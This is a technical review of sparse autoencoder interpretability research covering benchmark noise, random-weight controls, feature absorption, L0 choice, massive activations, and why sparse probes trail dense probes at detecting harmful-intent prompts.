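Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and reads layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. He changed only the random seed between runs, so any spread in the scores is noise from the test. The seed determines, for example, which 1,000 latents the auto-interpretation test samples.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
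|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
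| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest gap between two SAEs that is unlikely to be noise when someone has scored each of them once. If a single score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. For a 95% test with a known $s$, one would multiply this by 1.96. But an estimate of $s$ from five runs is itself uncertain, so the right multiplier comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom and is 2.776:

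$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \cdot \sqrt{2} \cdot s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For SCR with 500 deleted latents, $s$ is 0.022, so the threshold is 3.93 × 0.022 = 0.086. If one SAE scores 0.35 and another 0.41, the gap of 0.06 is too small to show which is better. For TPP with 50 deleted latents, the threshold is almost as large as the average score.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs of each SAE it becomes

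$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $t_{2S-2}$ is the 95% multiplier for $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. Five runs of each SAE give 2.306 × 0.632 × 0.022, or about 0.032. The paper's appendix puts the threshold at roughly 1.6$s$ for three runs and 1.0$s$ for five, but its own formula gives 2.3$s$ and 1.5$s$. Anyone using the method should take the larger values.

These thresholds fit one SAE best. Chanin estimates that the standard deviation varies by up to about a factor of two between SAEs, but his tables show a wider range for SCR with 500 latents, from 0.007 on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small. On the GPT-2 SAE, the minimum reliable difference would be about 0.24, more than the SAE's average score of 0.22. Comparing many SAE designs also produces false positives. Seven designs make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair on average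 would differ significantly at the 95% level by chance.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Re-running a test measures only the test's own noise. Showing that a new design is better also requires accounting for random variation in training, because two SAEs with the same design can differ if they start from different random weights. Chanin cites work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that only about 30% of latents recur when the same SAE is retrained with another seed.

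To measure the effect on scores, he trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The versions differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used, a small change of the kind developers often compare. He then split the variation in each of 34 scores into parts due to the version, the training seed and fluctuation between checkpoints. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven scores: four measures tied to reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. Even for sae-probes, it accounted for only about a quarter.

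On nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents, a different version ranked best for each of the three seeds. If the best of the four versions were chosen at random for each seed, this would happen 37.5% of the time (3/4 × 2/4), so Chanin treats it as an illustration and not as separate evidence.

Another possible explanation for the failure to separate the four versions is that they are about equally good at everything except reconstruction, in which case a score that found no difference would be right. Reconstruction error ranked them in the same order for every seed, so they do differ in that respect, but nobody knows their true quality in other respects.

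The tests distinguished SAEs better when the SAEs differed more. Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with an L0 of 50 and of 100, and divided the spread of scores between the four SAEs by the fluctuation between checkpoints of a single SAE. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing, 1.8 for auto-interpretation, and 1.0 or lower for both parts of the RAVEL score. At a ratio of 1, which SAE scores best at any one checkpoint is close to random. The rankings of these four SAEs had an average correlation of 0.44 across pairs of tests, compared with 0.08 for the four similar ones.

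### Scores that fall during training

Sparse probing, sae-probes, auto-interpretation and RAVEL's combined scores rose during training, as one would expect, but SCR and TPP scores often fell. With 50 or more deleted latents, both fell on all four SAEs over 1.5 billion training tokens. SCR with the standard 10 deleted latents fell on both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, but TPP with 10 deleted latents rose on all four SAEs.

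Chanin's slopes show that the scores can peak early and then get worse while reconstruction is still improving. He takes the declines to imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one by these scores, but the slopes don't establish this because they leave out the untrained SAE and the first 100 million tokens. In a separate test with 10 deleted latents, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both SCR and TPP.

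The decline in SCR might be real. The training loss has no term for keeping gender and profession in separate latents, so longer training might make an SAE worse at separating them. Tests on a language model cannot settle this, because nobody knows the model's true features.

### Artificial data with known features

Artificial activations avoid this problem. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin developed with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, generates them by summing features drawn from a fixed list of 16,384 random directions. About two thirds of the features form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data, each with 4,096 latents, and measured each SAE's true quality in two ways. The first matches the decoder directions one to one with the true directions and averages their cosine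 similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The second checks whether latents fire when their matching features are present.

He then rebuilt sparse probing, TPP and SCR with the artificial features in place of concepts and compared their rankings of the 35 SAEs with the true ranking. He could not test auto-interpretation or RAVEL this way, because the first needs real text and the second needs a real language model. The table gives each benchmark's rank correlation with the first measure of quality.

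| Test on artificial data | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on combined features (1, 4 or 16 latents) | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP on features too rare for the SAE's dictionary | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 latents) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked quality best, but its scores approached the maximum too early to rank good SAEs, so it can only weed out bad ones. For single features, probes with 16 latents had an accuracy above 0.99 on almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

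No setting of TPP passed both checks. With 10 latents, its score rose during training but was unrelated to the true quality. With 500 latents, it tracked quality on the artificial data but fell during training on the real model. It also tracked quality better on features that the SAE had no room to learn than on those it should have learned, which makes it unclear what the score measures.

How well SCR tracked SAE quality depended heavily on the setting. With 10 latents it did fairly well, but a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse. On three variations of the artificial data, the correlation between SCR score and quality at 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, though each figure comes from only five trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable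 of the six benchmarks. The artificial test used only one version of sparse probing, so it couldn't compare sae-probes with the original. The preference for sae-probes is based on its lower noise and its better separation of SAEs.

### SAEs with random parts

A score can be repeatable and still give high marks to an SAE that has learned little. To find out how high, Korznikov and colleagues trained three weakened versions of an SAE next to the normal one, on the same data:

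- In the Frozen Decoder version, each latent keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- In the Frozen Encoder version, random weights decide when each latent fires, and only the decoder learns.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder version, the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

If an SAE's latent directions are the model's features, an SAE with random directions should do much worse than a trained one. In the paper's main comparison, weakened SAEs matched fully trained ones in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The following scores are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. Explained variance is 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained.

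| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No weakened version of the SAE matched the trained SAE on every measure. The 0.69 on probing and the 0.73 on editing come from different versions. The Frozen Decoder SAE came close to the trained SAE on probing but was much worse at editing, while the Soft-Frozen SAE matched it on editing but fell behind on probing. The Frozen Encoder SAE did poorly on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

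The probing result is also partly due to a noisy test. With one latent, the gap is 0.029, smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin considers reliable for a single pair of scores on that test. But with five latents, the gap is 0.052, more than four times his threshold of 0.012. Repeating the comparison with sae-probes, whose thresholds are below 0.01, would give a clearer answer.

Significance tests in the revised paper support the same conclusion. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better than the weakened version in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The paper says that about a quarter of these gaps are not significant, but 19 of 60 is closer to a third. Either way, "match" is too strong a word for most of the comparisons.

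The editing results at the other two sites add little. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it would leave the other attributes alone. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained one. On Llama, one weakened SAE explained none of the variance and its probe did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Only the layer 12 result, where the trained SAE reached 0.72, is far enough above 0.5 for a useful comparison.

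### How random the controls are

The Soft-Frozen Decoder did best on editing, but it is also the least random of the three. Each latent's direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the region that any latent's direction can reach under this limit. But a direction with 0.8 of its length along the random start can have the remaining 0.6 along a feature, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its cosine similarity with the feature is then about 0.6, whereas a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has about 0.02, so a Soft-Frozen SAE can learn a good deal about a feature. They also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with a feature, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637,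 so the limit matters less than the geometry might suggest.

In the two fully frozen versions, half of the SAE is still trained. Chanin also tested an SAE whose only learned parameter was a single threshold, which he tuned to match the trained SAE's L0. In another test, he shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but had another latent's direction. The scores below come from a reduced version of SAEBench, so they can be compared with one another but not with those in the earlier table.

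| Test | Trained SAE | Decoder shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

All six tests separated the trained SAE from the fully random one. This is evidence against the strongest reading of the frozen-weights study, which is that SAEBench cannot distinguish learning from chance. But the random SAE's probing accuracy was 0.744, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a reader who saw only that score might think the SAE had learned something. Shuffling the decoder did not change the scores on sparse probing, sae-probes or auto-interpretation, because these tests use only the encoder. A good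 score on them is therefore not evidence that adding a latent's decoder direction will steer a model.

Other researchers have randomised the language model's weights instead of the SAE's. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs get similar auto-interpretation and reconstruction scores on trained models and on randomly initialised ones, which have learned nothing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports the same for auto-interpretation on GPT-2. The random model's latents did not recur when the SAE was retrained with other seeds, so the paper recommends also checking whether latents recur.

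A random control can also show where an SAE has an advantage. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used SAE latents to predict whether clinical trials would be completed. The SAE probe was 7.9 percentage points more accurate than a probe on neurons but only 1.8 points more accurate than one on random directions, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +4.9. A comparison with neurons alone would have made the SAE look much more useful than it was. *SAE-Audit* also chose the single best latent for each attribute of a trial on half of the trials and scored it on the other half. On this test, the SAE's F1 score was 0.18 higher than that of random directions. The SAE therefore concentrated concepts into single latents better, but this hardly helped the prediction.

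### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues also trained four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. This can happen when latents represent mixtures of features. For example, an SAE with latents for $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$ can exactly rebuild the activation $3f_1 + f_2$ as $2(f_1 + f_2) + (f_1 - f_2)$, using two active latents, just as many as the true features would need. The sparsity penalty should work against such mixtures, because $f_1$ alone would need two of these latents instead of one, but evidently it doesn't always do so.

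The exception was TopK, which recovered features much better. Its advantage did not carry over to real activations, where weakened TopK SAEs were again competitive with the fully trained one. The first abstract said that SAEs recover 9% of true features and "fail at their core task". In the abstract for the ICML 2026 listing, Korznikov and colleagues limited the claim to three of the four designs and concluded that current metrics cannot establish that features are meaningful.

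The artificial features in this experiment fired independently, while real features are often correlated. The researchers argue that correlations would only make the task harder, and they also ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench. There, the learned direction closest to a true feature had an average cosine similarity to it of 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.50 for the other three designs. Chanin's 35 SAEs on the same benchmark, which follow its recommended settings, scored 0.56 to 0.79 on a related but not identical measure. The contrast suggests that how many features an SAE recovers depends a lot on how it is trained. The 7% to 9% figure is not an estimate for SAEs on language models.

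### Which results the noise affects

Noise in the benchmark scores does not explain the SAEs' large losses. Chanin did not audit AxBench, but prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE there, and no plausible amount of seed noise would explain that difference. Fomin's dense probe also clearly beat the SAE probe on new datasets. Small differences deserve more caution. Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average score, but it is only safe to conclude that the SAE probes did not help.

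Claims that a new SAE design is better than an old one are more open to doubt, because they often depend on small gaps, on SCR and TPP, or on a single training run. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs lead by 30% to 40% on SCR, which is too much to be noise from the test itself. SCR with 20 latents averages 0.263 on the Gemma Scope SAE, so a 30% lead would be about 0.08, and the minimum reliable difference is about 0.03. But a higher SCR score may not mean a better SAE. Matryoshka's lead on sparse probing and RAVEL is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on SCR or TPP.

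A developer with a new design can do better with little extra compute. Chanin reports that training one SAE on 300 million tokens takes about three hours on a single high-end GPU, so training three seeds each of the old and new designs would take about 18 hours. Korznikov and colleagues propose also training the three frozen versions of the new design with the same data and settings, then comparing the gaps score by score instead of giving a single pass or fail. Training three seeds of each frozen version would add roughly 27 hours. Running sae-probes takes only 5 to 15 minutes per SAE once the language model's activations are stored, so nearly all of the time goes to training.

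## Finding out why an SAE lost

Noise in the benchmarks does not explain the large losses, so the cause must lie in the SAEs, in how experimenters used them, or in the tasks. The remedy depends on the cause. If a dictionary has no latent for a concept, a better-trained SAE might have one. But if the model represents the concept as a mixture of hundreds of features, no small set of latents will capture it, however good the SAE is.

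### Information lost in reconstruction

An SAE only approximates the activation $x$, and a method that works from the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ cannot use anything in the error $e = x - \hat{x}$. Training minimises squared error, so omitting a direction along which activations hardly vary adds little to the loss. An SAE that explains 99% of the variance could omit a direction that accounts for 0.5% of it, and a probe might need that direction.

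To test for this, Smith and colleagues trained one dense linear probe for harmful intent on the original activations and another on the reconstructions. Both could use the whole vector, so a small $k$ or a poor choice of latents cannot explain a gap between their scores. The table shows how much lower the reconstruction probe's AUROC was.

| SAE | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kind | OOD prompts |
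|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The probe on the original activations scored about 0.999 on the OOD prompts, so the reconstruction probe must have scored about 0.95. It ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in roughly 1 of 20 pairs, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the original probe.

The tiny gaps on familiar prompts mean the reconstruction still separates harmful from harmless requests there. The OOD gap could arise because the SAE dropped the part of the signal that carries over to new jailbreaks, or because the SAE kept that part but the probe learned to rely on something else. Training a probe on the reconstructions of half the OOD prompts and testing it on the other half would help tell these apart. A high score would mean the reconstructions kept the signal.

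Fine-tuning on chats closed about half of the gap between SAE probes and the dense probe, but reduced the out-of-distribution gap by only about a fifth. It probably helped more by aligning single latents with the concept than by preserving more information.

The reconstruction probe does not measure everything that the latents contain. Since the decoder is linear,

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

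A probe on the reconstruction is therefore a probe on the latents in which latent $i$ must have the weight $w \cdot d_i$. When there are more latents than dimensions, some other weighting might do better. Fomin's SAE probe could weight every latent freely and still lost on new datasets, so this restriction is unlikely to be the main problem.

### Latents with gaps

A latent can look right in every example a person checks and still fail to fire on some instances of its concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied this using the task of naming a word's first letter. In one Gemma Scope SAE, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S and detects them with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although a linear probe classifies that token correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

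The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 does. Removing latent 1085 damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. Removing everything in it except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

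The sparsity penalty causes feature absorption, in which the latent for a general feature stays off when the latent for a more specific feature fires. In a toy model, a general feature is present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. If the SAE has a separate latent for each feature, an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 latents fire per input. The SAE can instead give the specific latent the sum of both directions and keep the general latent off whenever the specific one fires. This lowers the average to 0.25 and reconstructs the activation equally well, so training favors this solution.

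Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which several latents divide a concept between them. For example, one SAE has a latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for those starting with uppercase "L". Splitting hurts a probe that uses only one of these latents, but a probe that uses both recovers the concept. The usual test adds latents to a $k$-sparse probe one at a time and counts a split whenever the F1 score rises by more than 0.03.

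The absorption test starts where the splitting test ends:

1. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all of the main latents for that letter are silent.
2. Remove each active latent in turn and measure the effect on the model's spelling.
3. Count an absorption if one latent has by far the largest effect and its direction has a component along the probe's.
4. Divide the count by the number of tokens that the probe correctly identified as starting with that letter.

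Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the linear probe on the task. The test probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed concept. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this layer limit in SAEBench by replacing the removal step with a comparison of projections onto the probe's direction.

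Absorption is a plausible reason why single latents did poorly at detecting harmful intent. A latent for dangerous requests might fail to activate on one kind of weapon because that weapon has its own latent. A probe with more latents can add the weapon's latent only if the training data contain that weapon, so absorption would hurt detection most on new kinds of prompt. There is little direct evidence for this, since most measurements of absorption concern spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts, which is closer to the task of detecting harmful intent.

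### How Matryoshka SAEs try to close the gaps

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the loss so that absorption no longer pays. They choose a list $\mathcal{M}$ of increasing dictionary sizes, and for every size $m$ in it, the first $m$ latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves:

$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

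The last term is an auxiliary loss that TopK SAEs also use. Sparsity comes from a BatchTopK rule.

Suppose the activation for "short" is $s + t$, where $s$ stands for "starts with S", $t$ stands for the word itself, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. The smallest dictionary contains the S latent but not the one for "short". Its squared error is 1 if the S latent fires, because $t$ is missing, and 2 if it doesn't. An ordinary SAE avoids this extra error because its latent for "short" can supply the missing $s$.

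On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the general features, while the ordinary SAE absorbed them. On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption than the ordinary SAE and slightly worse reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues also trained ordinary SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. The SAE with 300 latents had one for female words that fired on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the corresponding female-words latent no longer fired on it, so the extra capacity had made the general latent worse.

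### Missing latents and the random seed

An SAE may also lack a latent for the concept, especially if the concept is rare, as many behaviours that people want to monitor are. Frequent features get latents first because representing them reduces the reconstruction error more. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data in which feature frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs to about 1 in 300,000. Most SAE designs missed the great majority of features, and the ones they recovered were almost exclusively the most frequent.

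To check whether an SAE lacks a latent for a concept, one can train a dense probe for the concept and compare its direction with each latent's. Chanin and colleagues did this for letters and found that one latent, or at most a couple, clearly stood out for each probe. If no latent stands out, the SAE may lack the concept, or the model may spread it over many features.

Retraining an SAE with another random seed shows how much of its dictionary depends on the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity. It counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The 30% that Chanin cites comes from SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. With 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M,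 two seeds shared 42%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. Many of the unmatched latents had good descriptions, so any single SAE misses interpretable features.

Features overlapped less across seeds in larger dictionaries and more in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Nobody can check this on Gemma Scope because, according to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind initialised all of its SAEs with the same seed.

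This is stronger evidence against one true list of features than against SAEs as detectors. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, stable latents carry most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface forms. Groups of unstable latents often span the same few dimensions in each run but divide them differently. Changing the seed should therefore have little effect on a probe that can use a whole group, but it may have a large effect on a single latent. Training SAEs with three seeds and comparing the best single latent for the concept would show whether an SAE lost because of an unlucky seed.

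### The wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features that are really active, although most papers treat it as a free choice between sparsity and reconstruction. They built artificial activations from 50 correlated features with a true L0 of 11. SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly, but with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features.

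A low L0 leaves too few latents to represent everything in the input, so an SAE can reduce its error by adding to each latent a little of the features that usually occur with it. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had 4.88, so anyone choosing between them on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity would reject the correct one. Features that tend not to occur together also contaminate latents, but with a negative sign, so a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

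Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test for a good L0 needs no labels. Mixed latents share components, so their decoder directions resemble one another. The test involves training SAEs at several values of L0 and computing the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way matched the one with the best sparse-probing performance. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low.

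The choice of L0 may explain part of the losses, particularly where someone used a very sparse SAE because its latents had descriptions online. But Kantamneni and colleagues used the SAE with the highest L0 at each width for their main tests, and their SAE probes still lost to the baselines.

### Very large activations

Some tokens, often the first in a text, have a few extremely large values in their activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in ten language models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways by combining several latents whose other components cancel, and each seed finds a different combination. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run.

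The dominant direction also inflates the reconstruction score. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of the other variance}}{\text{unexplained share of all variance}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

When the dominant direction holds 95% of the variance ($w_1 = 0.95$), the relative error on the rest is about 20 times the reported error. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of all variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

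The fix is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 latents recurred across seeds before this change, and 73% to 99.5% did afterward. Reconstruction of everything other than the dominant direction improved by 0.8% to 33.9%.

It hardly helped with detection. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four tasks (two on sentiment, one on news topics and one on emotions), averaging the activations over up to 64 tokens. The table gives the mean accuracy.

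| Model | 20 latents | 20 latents, after repair | 100 latents | 100 latents, after repair | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 75.1% | 74.8% | 79.0% | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 79.3% | 83.3% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 82.9% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.8% | 80.1% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

The dense probe won on all eight models in this test, even against 100 latents from the repaired SAE. A probe given only the dominant direction was 38% to 40% accurate, little better than guessing, and removing that direction from the dense probe's input made almost no difference. The direction therefore contains little information useful for these tasks. These SAEs were small, with four times as many latents as activation dimensions, and were trained on only 5 million tokens, so the gap may be a different size for Gemma Scope.

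Large activations matter more when latents are chosen by how much damage removing them does. Delisle and Tan used five such latents to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are". On Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the ordinary ranking but worked 31.9% of the time once they excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction. On Gemma 2 2B, the success rate was about 64% either way. Gemma 2 has the mildest form of the problem, and the reconstruction scores of the original Gemma Scope SAEs are hardly inflated, so large activations explain little about the tests on Gemma Scope. For Gemma Scope 2, however, the error outside the dominant direction is about twice the reported error.

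### A concept with no short description

All of these causes assume that a good enough SAE would win. Smith and colleagues considered four explanations for their result on harmful intent, and one of them drops that assumption:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts, so even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it.
- It may be a simple function of a few concepts that the SAE has not learned cleanly.
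- The SAE may lack some of the necessary directions, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
- The SAE may represent misleading patterns in the training data as cleanly as the real signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real signal.

An invented example shows how a perfect SAE could lose to a dense probe. Suppose that 400 independent features are each 0.2 standard deviations more active on harmful prompts. A dense probe can add up all 400 through a single direction, which separates the two classes by $0.2\sqrt{400} = 4$ standard deviations. If the sums follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is about 0.998. The best 20 latents of a perfect SAE separate the classes by only 0.89 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.74, and 100 latents give about 0.92.

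Harmful intent is probably not as diffuse as this, since a handful of latents nearly matched the dense probe on familiar prompts. Those latents may still have covered only the kinds of harm in the training set. Smith and colleagues point out that if the concept is vague because it depends on the labellers' values, it is surprising that the dense probe generalised so well.

The explanation based on misleading patterns has less support. Smith and colleagues had already removed the misleading patterns they found, which helped both kinds of probe. Kantamneni and colleagues gained little by discarding latents that looked irrelevant.

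Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on shifted data. They reasoned that a probe can learn noise, which fails on any new example, misleading patterns, which work until the data change, or the true signal, which continues to work. Linear probes and sparse SAE probes were both nearly perfect on new examples from the training distribution, so noise was not the problem, and the OOD result depended on which probe relied more on the true signal. A perfect SAE would have clean latents for misleading patterns too. If most harmful training prompts happened to be in capital letters, it would have a latent for capital letters, and a sparse probe might well choose it.

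### Which faults better training could fix

Smith and colleagues guess that several of their four explanations apply. They think better SAEs might fix unclean and missing latents, but that a concept with no simple description is a sign of a fundamental problem. They warn that telling fixable problems from fundamental ones is extremely hard.

Some faults need a different training objective, because more training with the same one won't fix them. Absorption, for example, lowers the ordinary loss, as Chanin and colleagues prove for their toy model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, so training moves away from it. In their experiments, an SAE that started with too low an L0 did not fully recover when they raised it, while one that started too high did. Starting high is therefore safer when the right value is unknown.

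Absorption is the best candidate for a fixable fault because changing the objective has already reduced it. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels. Researchers still test newer designs, such as the one in *Tree SAE* (2026), on first-letter tasks. Comparing them with a dense probe on a task with shifted data would be more useful.

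Seed dependence looks harder to remove. Removing the dominant direction made the most influential latents reproducible, but the share of all latents that recurred across seeds stayed between 44% and 68%. Penalizing the size of activations raises that share, though L1 penalties also make activations too small.

An SAE learns its dictionary without knowing the task, which is a limit of the method itself. When labels are plentiful and the test data resemble the training data, a dense probe can already use any direction in the activations, so fixing every fault above would at best let a linear probe on the latents perform nearly as well. On shifted data, a repaired SAE has more room to improve, and the reconstruction gap of 0.039 can be used to measure progress. Closing that gap would show that the SAE keeps the information a detector needs, but a sparse probe would still have to pick the right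 latents.

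## Finding unknown patterns in data and models

Because an SAE learns without labels, it may be more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs have a mixed record because they are weak tools for acting on known concepts but strong tools for discovering unknown ones.

### Acting on concepts and discovering them

Detection, steering and unlearning start with a concept that someone has already chosen. For example, someone might want to detect whether a text mentions dogs or make the model talk about a bridge. In discovery, the goal is to find a concept that answers a question, such as what makes readers click on a headline. The concept itself can be familiar, since "unknown" here refers to its connection to the data or model. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

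Peng and colleagues give two reasons why SAEs should do better at discovery. One is that a dense probe or a prompt needs a named concept to start from, while an SAE supplies a list of candidate concepts short enough to search and specific enough to be informative. Their example is a study by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who used a close relative of the SAE to examine how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and before the model began the second, a unit for "rabbit" was active. The second line ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model plans its rhymes ahead, and experiments that changed the activations confirmed it. A unit for animals in general would not have shown whether the model had planned the rhyme.

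The other reason is that errors matter less. A latent that misses a third of the texts containing its concept is a poor detector, but for discovery it only has to suggest the concept. A person or a language model can then label the texts for that concept and test the idea on those labels, without using the latent again.

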